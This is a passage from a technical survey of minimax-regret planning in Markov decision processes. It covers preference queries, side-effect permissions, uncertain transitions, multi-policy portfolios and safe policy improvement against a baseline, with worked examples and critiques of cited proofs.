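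The set of reward functions that agree with this advice may not be a polytope, because it is a union of regions, one for each policy that takes a in s, where that policy is optimal. The 2009 mixed-integer program can still handle this set, because the planner only has to fix I(s, a), the variable that marks the rival's choice of action, at 1.

Benavent and Zanuttini also propose a richer kind of advice, in which the user names the outcome she hopes for. Suppose a navigation device recommends the shorter of two roads, but the driver prefers the other for its view of a canyon. If she says only "take the other road here", the device may switch back to the shorter road at the next junction. If she adds that she wants to see the canyon, the device learns something about the value of the view and can stay on the longer road until she has seen it.

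They assume that the user names the next state s′ with the largest value of P(s′ | s, a)(V(s′) − Vmin), which is the probability of reaching s′ multiplied by its advantage over the worst state, whose value is Vmin. Subtracting Vmin ensures that adding the same amount to every reward, which never changes the best policy, doesn't change the advice either.

They simulated a user on random MDPs with 20 to 50 states. Bound queries were better at reducing max regret, but advice was much better at reducing the loss under the user's actual reward function. The two measures can differ because max regret covers every reward function still in 𝓡, including many that are far from the true one. (Benavent and Zanuttini also report a higher max regret with advice than without it. An exact calculation could not give this result if it used the reduced 𝓡 and the same starting distribution throughout.)

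Giving advice one piece at a time usually worked best. On the random MDPs, fewer than ten pieces of action advice, each given in response to the planner's latest policy, did better than an average of 17 pieces given all at once. On these MDPs, naming the desired outcome helped considerably when the user gave all her advice at once. It made no difference on grids, where the desired outcome of a move is the next square.

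The results were different in a model where every shortest route to the goal passes through one state of unknown reward. Advice given one piece at a time did badly, but advice about desired outcomes did very well when the user gave it all at once. For the piecemeal advice, Benavent and Zanuttini had chosen states using the current solution and halve largest gap rules, which had difficulty finding useful states away from the planner's current route. A rule that works for bound queries may therefore be a poor guide to where advice is needed.

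### Asking which side effects matter

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) addresses the case where the planner knows the reward for its task but not which other changes to the environment the user would mind. A robot that has to turn off a switch might dirty a carpet, move a box or leave a door open on the way. The user has said that some features are free to change and that others must stay as they are, but has not mentioned the rest.

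The robot treats changing any unmentioned feature as forbidden until the user permits it. In the linear program for the best policy, it sets the occupancy frequencies to 0 in every state where a forbidden feature has changed. The resulting policy is safe but may be slow, so the robot asks the user a single question about which of up to k features it may change.

Many features are not worth asking the user about. Zhang and colleagues look for every policy that would be optimal for some combination of permissions, which is similar to finding the nondominated policies. A feature is relevant only if at least one of these policies changes it. For example, a box in a corner that no good route passes is irrelevant, whatever the user thinks of it.

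They then apply minimax regret to the choice of question instead of the choice of policy. The regret of a question is how much more value the robot could have achieved by asking the best question of the same size. Its max regret is its largest regret over everything the user might permit, and the robot asks the question with the smallest max regret.

Suppose the safe route takes 10 steps, a route across carpet A takes 4, and a route across carpets B and C takes 1. If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should ask about A, because permission for B or C alone is useless. The calculation for two features is as follows.

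| Question | Worst case | Max regret |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The user permits only A, so the robot takes 10 steps instead of 4 | 6 |
| A and B | The user permits only B and C, so the robot takes 10 steps instead of 1 | 9 |
| A and C | The user permits only B and C, so the robot takes 10 steps instead of 1 | 9 |

The best pair leaves out the best single feature, so a robot that builds its question one feature at a time could choose badly. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the best question without evaluating every combination. It works with a small set of features and adds to it only when the adversary's best reply involves a feature outside the set. Once it has found the adversary's reply to one question, it also skips any later question that can do no better against that same reply.

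In 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets, the algorithm was faster than an exhaustive search and always found an equally good question. A greedy method adapted from Viappiani and Boutilier often did as well when k, the number of features the robot could ask about, was small, but it fell behind for larger k. The difference was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. When k was close to the number of unknown features, even a random question was good.

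A poorly chosen question can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has permitted. But the guarantee covers only features in the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers agents that are unaware of their side effects, and such agents would not know what to ask. A robot may also have no safe policy to begin with. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

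### Simulated users and unreliable answers

The tests of updated lists, interactive value iteration, advice and side-effect questions all used simulated users who made no mistakes. A wrong comparison or piece of advice can do the same damage as a wrong answer to a bound query, and one mistaken permission lets a robot change something the user wanted left alone.

Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, adapted interactive value iteration to a tutor who makes mistakes. They assume that the tutor prefers one collection of rewards to another with probability

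1 / (1 + exp(−c·d)),

where d is the difference between their true values and c is the tutor's precision. With c = 1, the tutor gives the right answer 73% of the time when d is 1 and 95% of the time when d is 3, so mistakes are most common when the two collections are almost equally good. The planner finds the reward values that best explain all the answers so far. It then estimates its own uncertainty by repeating the calculation on random resamples of those answers, and asks the tutor only when the model can't make a confident prediction.

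The planner in this version isn't given the transition probabilities and learns by acting. In simulations with 100 to 500 states, no more than a fifth of the comparisons that needed either the tutor or the model went to the tutor. On average, the values the planner learned differed from those produced by ordinary learning with the true rewards by no more than 1% of the largest single reward. But each run lasted 100,000 steps, so even a tenth of the comparisons could mean thousands of questions. Weng and colleagues did not vary the tutor's error rate, so the tests don't show how many mistakes the method can tolerate.

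Tolerating mistakes also weakens minimax regret's guarantee, because a bound on the loss holds only with some probability when the answers it relies on may be wrong.

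## Regret when the transitions are uncertain too (2013 to 2026)

The methods described so far assume that the transition probabilities are known, but often they are known only roughly. In medicine, for example, two patients with the same symptoms may respond differently to the same treatment. From 2013, researchers extended minimax regret to MDPs in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain.

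### What unknown transitions change

When the transitions are known, the planner can choose the occupancy frequencies f directly, because they don't depend on the rewards. If the transitions are uncertain too, the flow equations contain unknown probabilities, and a policy has different frequencies under each possible model. The planner therefore has to choose action probabilities π(s, a) that are the same for every model. Requiring each model's frequencies to match those probabilities multiplies decision variables together, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

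The planner also can't rely on checking only the extreme transition probabilities to find a policy's maximum regret. Suppose a gate opens with unknown probability p. Behind it, one action always gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 1 with the same probability p. A policy that takes the uncertain action has an expected reward of p² and the best policy has an expected reward of p, so the regret is p − p². This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, but 0.25 when p is 0.5.

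### Minimising regret over a sample of models

In 2013, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the full set of models with a finite sample. Each sampled model q has its own rewards and transitions for a process that ends after H steps. The planner solves each model separately to find its best value V*_q, and then solves:

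minimise δ
subject to, for every model q, state s, action a and step t,
V*_q − Σ α(s) Vᵗ_q(s) ≤ δ at t = 0
Vᵗ_q(s) = Σ πᵗ(s, a) Qᵗ_q(s, a)
Qᵗ_q(s, a) = rᵗ_q(s, a) + γ Σ Pᵗ_q(s′ | s, a) Vᵗ⁺¹_q(s′).

The policy π has no subscript q because the planner must use the same one in every model. The difficulty is the product of π and Q. If the policy is deterministic, π is 0 or 1 and big-M constraints can replace the product exactly. For randomised policies, Ahmed and colleagues write the product as a difference of two squares,

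πQ = ((Q + π)/2)² − ((Q − π)/2)²,

and approximate each square by straight segments between chosen break points. Both versions are mixed-integer programs. If the squares of neighbouring break points differ by ε and there are |A| actions, the approximation changes the calculated regret by at most

|A| ε (1 − γᴴ⁻¹) / (4(1 − γ)).

This bound doesn't cover sampling error. A model outside the sample may give a larger regret than any model in it, so the calculated max regret is no longer a guarantee. To reduce the risk, Ahmed and colleagues choose samples whose optimal policies disagree as much as possible. On a grid of 16 squares, they selected 15 models from 250 this way, and regret on all 250 was within 10% of regret on the 15. That is encouraging, but the 250 included the 15, and the test provides little evidence about rare models unlike any of the 250.

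The program also quickly becomes slow as the number of states grows. In 2017, Ahmed and colleagues tested it on a disaster-rescue problem in which a planner crosses a grid with uncertain obstacles and rewards. Finding a randomised policy took 27 minutes with 16 states and 15 models. With 24 states, the calculation reached its one-hour limit.

### Cumulative regret

Ahmed and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute that is easier to minimise, which they later called cumulative expected myopic regret. In each state it compares the reward of the chosen action with R*(s), the highest immediate reward available there, and adds up the differences:

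c(s) = Σ π(s, a) [R*(s) − r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′)].

Uncertainty is independent if the rewards and transitions for each action in each state can take any of their possible values, whatever the values for other state-action pairs. The planner can then minimise the worst-case c by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step and solving a small linear program for the action probabilities in each state. In an inventory problem with room for 30 items, this took 24 seconds, while the mixed-integer programs for true regret had not finished after an hour.

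The substitute can be badly wrong because R*(s) leaves out everything that happens later. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of three cells in a row with a reward only in the last. A planner that stays in the first cell has a cumulative regret of 0, since no action there gives an immediate reward, but it never reaches the reward in the last cell.

Cumulative regret can also exceed true regret. Suppose one action pays 10 and ends the process, while another pays 9 and leads to a further 9. The second action is optimal, so its true regret is 0, but its cumulative regret is 1. This example contradicts a proposition in the 2013 paper that cumulative regret never exceeds true regret. The 2017 paper instead says that cumulative regret is neither an upper nor a lower bound on true regret. The two measures agree when the best immediate reward is the same in every state.

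The 2017 paper adds a method that reduces true regret by changing the policy one time step at a time. With the other steps fixed, the frequencies before that step and the values after it don't change, so each model's value is linear in the probabilities being chosen. The method solves a linear program for each step in turn and repeats until regret stops falling. The result may be only a local optimum. On the rescue grids, the method had slightly lower regret on the 250 test models than the mixed-integer programs, even on the smallest grid, and it handled 100 states in under six minutes.

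### A Bellman equation for regret

Cumulative regret suits dynamic programming because it is a sum of losses at individual steps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes showed in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that true regret is also such a sum if each loss is measured against the best long-run value. They state the result for a planner that minimises the cost of reaching a goal, but the same argument works for discounted rewards.

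Let V*(s) be the best value achievable from state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The loss from that one action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a). If the planner follows π afterwards instead of acting optimally, it loses a further reg(s′) from the next state. Averaging over actions and next states gives

reg(s) = Σ π(s, a) [V*(s) − Q*(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)].

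We can check this by replacing reg with V* − V on both sides, where V is the value of π. The future V* terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary equation for V.

For a set of possible models, Rigter and colleagues turn the equation into a minimax calculation:

reg(s) = min over a, max over q, of [V*_q(s) − Q*_q(s, a) + γ Σ P_q(s′ | s, a) reg(s′)].

The planner chooses an action, the adversary chooses the worst model for that step, and the calculation repeats until the values converge. Rigter and colleagues claim that this method is exact when uncertainties are independent. They argue that an adversary gains nothing by choosing a new model for each action, because independence means that the choices together form one possible model.

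The argument is correct for rewards and transitions but leaves out the benchmark V*, which depends on what is possible in later states. For example, a planner can stop with a reward of 7 or go on to a choice between a sure reward of 4 and an uncertain reward r between 0 and 10, with no discounting. Only r is unknown, so the uncertainty is independent. One possible policy is to go on and then take the sure 4.

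| | Loss from going on | Loss from taking the sure action | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| r = 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Adversary chooses r separately at each step | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The policy's true max regret is 6, but the step-by-step calculation gives 9. The calculation also considers only deterministic choices, so in the original two-action example it gives a minimax regret of 4, although a planner that randomises can achieve 2.4. It is therefore safer to treat the result as an upper bound in both the independent and the coupled case.

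Uncertainty is coupled when learning one number reveals something about others. A user's unknown reward function is usually coupled because the user's preferences stay the same throughout the process, and a single preference often affects the reward in many states, as in the dementia-assistance model. An adversary that picks a new reward function at each step is therefore too powerful, which is the original problem with splitting regret into stages.

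### Limiting how often the model can change

For coupled uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps, after the planner has chosen an option, which is a plan for the next n steps. The calculated regret is still an upper bound, and multiplying n by a whole number never raises the minimum calculated regret. If the planner faces the two-action choice twice with the same r, taking each action once has a calculated regret of 10 with n = 1 and 6 with n = 2, and 6 is correct.

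They also bound the error for n = 1. If the planner reaches the goal in at most H steps on average, the calculated max regret is too high by no more than

(δ_C + 2δ_V + 2δ_T C_max H) H.

Here δ_C is the largest difference between models in the cost of an action, δ_V is the largest difference between models in the best achievable cost, δ_T is the largest amount of probability that shifts between next states, and C_max is the highest cost of one step. The last term grows with the square of H, so the bound is of little use for long processes. With H = 20, δ_T = 0.1 and C_max = 1, that term is 80, but no policy that meets the conditions can have a regret above 20.

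To choose an option, the planner solves a mixed-integer program whose size grows exponentially with n. The total number of states mainly affects how many of these programs the planner has to solve, so the method can handle larger problems when n is small.

Rigter and colleagues tested n from 1 to 3 on three problems with coupled uncertainty. The first was choosing treatments over a week for patients with different underlying conditions, and the second was a version of the disaster-rescue grid. The third was steering an underwater glider through the Norwegian Sea without knowing the hour of departure, using 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. The table gives the average max regret of deterministic options as a fraction of the worst result of any tested method on the same problem.

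| Problem | True regret, n = 1 | True regret, n = 2 | True regret, n = 3 | Cumulative regret, n = 1 | Cumulative regret, n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Disaster rescue | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Glider | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Cumulative regret did much worse at every n, as the three-cell example suggests it might. Larger n also gave lower regret on 100 models that the planner hadn't used. The treatment problem had 140 states, three actions and 15 models, and solving it with n = 3 took 78 seconds. The mixed-integer program of Ahmed and colleagues did not solve it within ten minutes.

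### Preparing several policies

A single policy for very different models is bound to be a compromise. Lutz and colleagues consider cases where the planner will learn the true model shortly before it starts, but must prepare its policies earlier. A hospital, for example, may have to validate each treatment protocol clinically, so it can't have one for every type of patient. The planner prepares k policies and later uses whichever suits the true model best. The problem is

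min over π₁, …, π_k, max over M, min over i, of V*(M) − V(M, πᵢ),

where M ranges over a finite list of MDPs. In the two-action example with r equal to either 0 or 10, the best single deterministic policy has a max regret of 4, while a pair of policies, one for each action, has a max regret of 0.

The policies must be deterministic and can't depend on the past. The past could reveal which model applies, so a policy with memory could act differently in each model and would really be several policies. The ban on randomising is mainly to make computation easier, and it can raise the regret.

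Lutz and colleagues prove by reduction from 3-SAT that the problem is NP-hard even for k = 1. Each MDP represents one clause of the formula and has a state for every variable, where the policy's action sets that variable to true or false. The policy collects the reward only if its choices satisfy the clause.

Their algorithm, KAPS, contains two branch-and-bound searches. The outer search divides the MDPs into k groups, assigning one MDP at a time. The inner search finds the best shared policy for a group by repeatedly choosing an action in some state and either requiring or forbidding it. Under each set of restrictions, KAPS solves every MDP in the group separately and calculates how much the restrictions reduce its optimal value. A shared policy that obeys the restrictions can't do better in any MDP than a policy tailored to that MDP under the same restrictions, so the largest of these reductions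 is a lower bound on the shared policy's regret. KAPS uses this bound to discard branches. The outer search also uses the fact that adding an MDP to a group never reduces the group's regret.

With k = 1 and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for the mixed-integer program. In a taxi problem with uncertain weather and unreliable passengers, its policy had a max regret of 12.5. The mixed-integer program's policy had 21.3, and that of Rigter and colleagues' three-step method had 38.9. (Lutz and colleagues used a version of the three-step method whose policies ignore the time step, which removes one of its advantages.)

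Most of the benefit of extra policies came from the second one. Adding it eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in the smallest frozen-lake problem, where a walker on slippery ice doesn't know where the holes are. It reduced regret substantially in the other problems.

### The size of problems solved

The table gives the largest problem each method handled in these tests. The times come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide.

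| Method | States | Models | Time | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program, randomised policies (2017) | 16 | 15 | 27 minutes | Near-optimal for the sampled models |
| Improving one step at a time (2017) | 100 | 15 | 5.5 minutes | Local optimum |
| Regret Bellman equation, n = 3, treatment problem (2021) | 140 | 15 | 78 seconds | Upper bound on regret |
| KAPS, one policy, taxi problem (2026) | 501 | 6 | 197 seconds | Optimal deterministic policy |

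KAPS also found optimal pairs of policies for machine-maintenance problems within about 100 seconds. One test used problems with up to 501 states, and another used up to 100 MDPs. The MDPs differed only in their costs, so the planner knew the transitions.

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. KAPS solved the 501-state taxi problem, but after five minutes on a frozen lake with 64 states and 5 models, it still could not rule out a policy with 20% less regret. The taxi problem is small by ordinary standards. The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid, and nearly all of the 501 states are combinations of its position, the passenger's location and the destination.

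## Safe policy improvement by minimising regret against a baseline (2016)

Every kind of regret discussed so far measures a policy against the best one possible. A company or hospital that already has a working policy may want only an assurance that a new policy won't do worse, and a manager may refuse to deploy the new policy without it. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) treats this as a regret problem with the current policy as the benchmark.

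### The objective and its safety proof

Petrik and colleagues assume that the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Often the data are records of the policy in use, the baseline policy π_B. For each action a in each state s, the planner has an estimate P̂ of the probabilities of the next states and a limit e(s, a) on its error:

Σ |P*(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ e(s, a),

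where P* is the truth and the sum runs over the next states s′. If the estimate gives two next states probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true values are 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.2. The largest possible error is 2, so a limit of 2 tells the planner nothing.

Let Ξ be the set of all transition models ξ within these limits, and let ρ(π, ξ) be the value of policy π under model ξ. The planner solves

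max over π, min over ξ in Ξ, of ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ).

The difference is the new policy's gain over the baseline, which is the negative of its baseline regret. Maximising the worst-case gain is therefore the same as minimising the largest baseline regret.

The proof that the solution is safe takes two lines:

1. The baseline is itself a candidate and has a gain of 0 in every model, so the best worst-case gain is at least 0.
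2. The true model P* belongs to Ξ, so the solution's true gain is at least its worst-case gain, and therefore at least 0.

The planner doesn't need to know how well the baseline performs, only what it does in each state.

This objective can lead to a very different choice from minimax regret. Petrik and colleagues say that their method extends easily to uncertain rewards, so the two-action example can be used to compare the objectives. If r is 0, the minimax regret policy gives the user 2.4 less on average than a baseline that always takes the sure action. Any chance of taking the uncertain action risks a loss relative to that baseline, so the planner keeps the sure action. If the baseline always takes the uncertain action, the planner keeps that instead, because r might be 10. The recommendation therefore depends on what the user was already doing, and the planner may recommend no change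 when neither option is better in every model.

### The older test

Petrik and colleagues contrast their objective with what they call the standard approach. It finds a new policy by some other method and accepts it only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case:

min over ξ of ρ(π, ξ) ≥ max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ).

A policy that satisfies the inequality is certainly safe, but the two sides may use different models, even though only one model can be true. Petrik and colleagues show the problem with a two-step process. In the first step, the baseline takes an action with reward 0, while another action has reward 1. Both lead to the same second state, where the only action is worth either +10 or −10 (after discounting), depending on the model.

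| Model | Value of the baseline | Value of the new policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second step worth +10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Second step worth −10 | −10 | −9 | 1 |

The new policy is better by 1 whichever model is true. The older test rejects it because it compares the new policy's worst value, −9, with the baseline's best value, +10. Even the baseline would fail this test against itself, since −10 is less than +10. The new objective compares the two policies under each model and accepts the improvement.

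Knowing the baseline's true value doesn't solve the problem. In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015) assumed that a company has enough records to estimate this value accurately, which makes the right-hand side of the test a single number. In the example, a planner would accept the new policy if it knew the baseline was worth −10, but would still reject it if it knew the baseline was worth +10.

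The test also accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. Chow and colleagues describe a process that is equally likely to start in either of two separate MDPs. The planner has a very good model of the first and a poor model of the second. Suppose a new policy is certain to gain 2 in the first MDP, but in the second it could do anything from 5 worse to 5 better. If the planner adopts it in both, the worst-case gain is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5. Adopting it only in the first and keeping the baseline in the second is certain to gain 1 on average. A planner using the new objective finds this combination, while one that can only accept or reject the whole policy keeps the baseline in both MDPs.

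The advantage over the older test comes entirely from uncertain actions that the two policies share. The error limits apply to each state–action pair separately, so if the policies never take the same uncertain action in the same state, an adversary can choose the worst transitions for the new policy and the best for the baseline within a single model. The worst-case gain is then exactly the new policy's worst value minus the baseline's best value, as in the older test.

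### An improvement that requires randomising

A planner may need to randomise to improve on the baseline at all. Petrik and colleagues' second example has two possible models and no discounting. The planner first chooses between a sure reward of 2 and a risky action. In model 2, the risky action gives a reward of 1. In model 1, it leads to another choice, between rewards of 2 and 3. The baseline takes the risky action and then, in model 1, the reward of 2. Any improved policy would take the 3 instead, so only the first choice remains open.

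| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Gain in model 1 | Gain in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky action, then 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure action | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Each of these two with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each of the two deterministic policies gains nothing in one model, so neither guarantees an improvement. But they gain in different models, so an equal mixture of them gains 1/2 in both.

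Petrik and colleagues conclude from this example that the loss from using only deterministic policies is unbounded, meaning that no constant multiple of the best deterministic gain, here 0, can reach the best randomised gain. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, asked why a ratio was the right measure and noted that a difference would not give the same conclusion. In the example, the difference is only 1/2.

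### How far the result can fall short of the best policy

A safe policy may still be much worse than the best one. Let π* be the optimal policy under the true model and π_S the solution to the planner's problem. Petrik and colleagues prove that the loss ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_S, P*) is no larger than either of these two quantities:

- (2γR_max / (1 − γ)²) × (ē(π*) + ē(π_B))
- ρ(π*, P*) − ρ(π_B, P*)

Here R_max is the largest absolute value of any reward, and ē(π) is the average error limit for the actions that π takes, weighted by how often π visits each state under the true model. The second bound restates the safety guarantee that the new policy is no further from the optimum than the baseline.

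The first bound holds because π* was also a candidate. The planner chose π_S, so its worst-case gain must be at least as large as that of π*. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which a model in Ξ can undervalue π* plus the amount by which one can overvalue the baseline. For example, suppose the true values of the baseline and another policy are 1 and 3, but in one possible model both are worth 2. The other policy's worst-case gain is 0, so the planner may keep the baseline and lose 2. Petrik and colleagues use a case like this to show that the bound is tight.

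The paper compares this result with solving the estimated model as if it were exact. That method has no safety guarantee, and its loss is bounded by 2γR_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest error limit over all state-action pairs. The paper describes this as a weaker guarantee, because one poorly known action can make the bound very large even if good policies never take it. But the paper's own first bound adds two averages, so it is twice as large as the bound for the estimated model when every pair has the same error limit.

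Both bounds are loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the multiplier is 760, while no policy can be more than 40 worse than another. If every error limit is 0.1, the first bound is 152, which gives no information because it exceeds 40. The safety guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard, and that even finding the model that minimises one fixed policy's gain over the baseline is NP-hard. When the uncertainty is independent, finding the model that gives a single policy its lowest value is easy, because the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the possible transitions. Minimising the gain is harder because the adversary must control two MDPs with the same set of choices, making the new policy's value low and the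 baseline's value high.

Like the later proof by Lutz and colleagues, this one starts from satisfiability, the question of whether a logical formula can be made true. Petrik and colleagues' example is

(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b).

In some states, the adversary's choices assign each variable a value. In others, they mark the variable's value at each place it appears in the formula. The new policy's path runs through the bracketed clauses and ends with a value of −1 only if the marks make at least one term in every clause true. The baseline's path runs through the variables and ends with a value of +1 only if the marks match the assigned values. The gain can therefore be as low as −2 only if both conditions hold, which means that the assigned values make the formula true. In the example, setting b to true is enough.

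(The written proof swaps the two values in places. It also gives the two policies different actions in every state, so an adversary facing independent limits could choose different transitions for each and avoid the conflict. The argument for the worst-model problem seems to need a small repair, in which both policies take the same uncertain action and their paths separate at a later step with known transitions.)

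The NIPS reviewer who asked about the ratio also pointed out that the result depends on how the planner receives Ξ. If Ξ is a complete list of models, finding the worst one takes time proportional to the length of the list. The problem is hard because a short list of separate limits can describe exponentially many combinations.

A recent result on a related problem suggests that the difficulty remains even when the uncertainty is simple. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that finding the minimal robust regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainties are independent and each is a choice between two definite next states. It also proves that the problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as showing that a logical formula can't be made true.

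### Treating the baseline as exactly known

Petrik and colleagues propose a simple approximation that sets e(s, a) to 0 wherever a is the baseline's action in s and keeps the other limits. The baseline then has the same value in every remaining model, so subtracting that value no longer affects the choice of policy. The problem becomes a maximin problem, known as a robust MDP, which the planner can solve in polynomial time with independent limits of this kind.

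The method is exact if the planner knows the transitions for all of the baseline's actions. Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for expecting it to work well in other cases. First, organisations usually collect their data while running the baseline, so they have many observations of its actions. Second, an error in the transitions often affects both policies similarly, so it hardly changes the gain. In the two-step example, the approximation treats the shared second step as known and correctly finds a gain of 1.

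The safety guarantee no longer holds if the estimated transitions for the baseline are wrong. Suppose the baseline's action gives a reward of 10 with an estimated probability of 0.5, and otherwise gives 0. With an error limit of 0.8, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Another action always gives 6. The approximation treats the baseline's estimate as exact, so it values the baseline at 5 and switches to the other action for an apparent gain of 1. But if the true probability is 0.9, the baseline's expected reward is 9, and switching loses 3. The exact objective would keep the baseline because it accounts for this possible loss.

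The NIPS reviewers noticed this weakness. One asked how the method was better than solving a robust MDP with the original limits, since neither came with a guarantee. Another asked whether the result could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution. The example above suggests it can be, because the loss grows in proportion to the rewards.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, left the approximation out of their own comparison of methods for three reasons:

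- The assumption about the baseline is very restrictive. If the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, the planner sets all the limits to 0 and simply solves the estimated model.
- The method takes so much computation that it is difficult to check its safety by experiment except on simple tasks.
- To keep a safety guarantee, the planner has to add a conservative test, which consistently failed in their experiments.

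The first problem arises only with randomised baselines, and Petrik and colleagues had assumed a deterministic one. Laroche and colleagues' method also falls back on the baseline where data are scarce, but it was easier to extend to neural networks.

### The grid and battery experiments

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on two simulated problems, using these methods for comparison:

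- Solving the estimated model as if it were exact.
- Solving a robust MDP with the original limits, then applying the older test and keeping the baseline if the new policy fails.
- Subtracting γR_max e(s, a)/(1 − γ) from each reward, solving the resulting ordinary MDP, and then applying a similar test. (They used this method only in the first problem.)

The first problem is a grid of 36 states that loosely represents customers using a website. The 12 columns are stages of a visit and the three rows are levels of something like customer satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column and ranges from −3 to 5. Four actions move the customer left, right, up or down. A move left or right fails with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row, and sends the customer to a random column. The baseline is the policy that would be best if the rows didn't matter, a mistake a real company could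 plausibly make. Petrik and colleagues varied the number of observed transitions up to 3,000 and averaged the results over 40 runs.

With few observations, solving the estimated model could give a policy significantly worse than the baseline. The approximation improved on the baseline even then, and did significantly better than the other methods. It changed the baseline's action only where the errors were small. The reward adjustment was extremely conservative. With γ = 0.95, R_max = 1 and an error limit of 0.1, it would subtract 1.9 from a reward that can't exceed 1.

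This is encouraging for a method without a guarantee, especially because Petrik and colleagues collected the data with a policy that chose actions at random. The planner therefore had no extra observations of the baseline's actions, so their first reason for trusting the approximation didn't apply. But they reported averages over 40 runs, which don't show that the new policy was better than the baseline in every run.

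In the second problem, a trader buys and sells energy using a battery that loses capacity with use. The state consists of the battery's charge, its remaining capacity and the energy price, which has ten levels. The model has 1,000 state–action pairs, but the planner knows how the battery works and estimates only how prices move. The baseline comes from solving a version of the problem with three price levels. Low prices occur more often in the data than high ones, so the error limits vary widely between states.

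The approximation gave the best results in most cases, averaged over five runs with roughly 1,000 to 5,500 observations, but the differences were small. Petrik and colleagues plot improvement on a scale from −0.20% to 0.15%, so if the percentage label is correct, no method gained or lost much. They also report that a robust MDP with no baseline did about as well as solving the estimated model, which partly answers the reviewer who asked for that comparison.

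The approximation's assumption is also odd in this problem. The trader's actions don't affect how prices move, but the method treats price movements as exactly known after the baseline's trade and uncertain after any other. One NIPS reviewer called this unrealistic and asked whether it meant that the trader's action controlled the price. In practice, the assumption penalises departures from the baseline at price levels with few observations.

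### How much data the guarantee needs

The safety proof assumes that the true model lies within the error limits. When the limits come from data, the planner can ensure this only with high probability. Suppose the planner has N observations of action a in state s, and there are |S| states and |A| actions. Petrik and colleagues show that if the planner sets

e(s, a) = √( (2/N) ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

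for every pair, the true model belongs to Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. Rearranging gives the number of observations needed for a given error limit:

N = (2/e²) ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ).

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, δ = 0.05 and e = 0.1, the logarithm is about 705 and N is about 141,000. For all 10,000 state–action pairs, the planner needs about 1.4 billion observations. The term 2^|S|, which allows for any state following any other, contributes 693 of the 705. Chow and colleagues give the underlying inequality for any number of possible outcomes. If the planner knows in advance that each action can lead to only ten particular states, it can therefore replace 2^|S| with 2¹⁰ and needs only about 3,800 observations per pair.

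| Possible next states | Error limit | Observations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 141,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 564,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.026 | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3,800 |

The third row is roughly where the first bound on the loss begins to give any information when γ is 0.95.

The exact method remains safe when data is scarce, but the error limits are wider, so the planner finds fewer changes that are sure to help and keeps more of the baseline. With too few observations, it may change nothing. Laroche and colleagues calculated that the largest error limit would have been 2 in all their experiments, which makes the bound for solving the estimated model trivial.

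The two experiments of 2016 had very different amounts of data by this measure. In the grid, 3,000 observations spread evenly over 144 state–action pairs would give about 21 per pair. With δ = 0.05, the formula then gives an error limit of about 1.77, which lets an adversary move 88% of an action's probability to the worst state. In the battery problem, the planner has to learn only ten distributions, one per price level, each over ten outcomes. If the 5,500 observations were spread evenly over the price levels, the limit would be about 0.21. A few thousand observations can therefore give useful guarantees when the planner already knows most of the dynamics, but usually not when it has to learn every transition from data.

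## Why exact regret methods do not carry over to deep reinforcement learning (2020)

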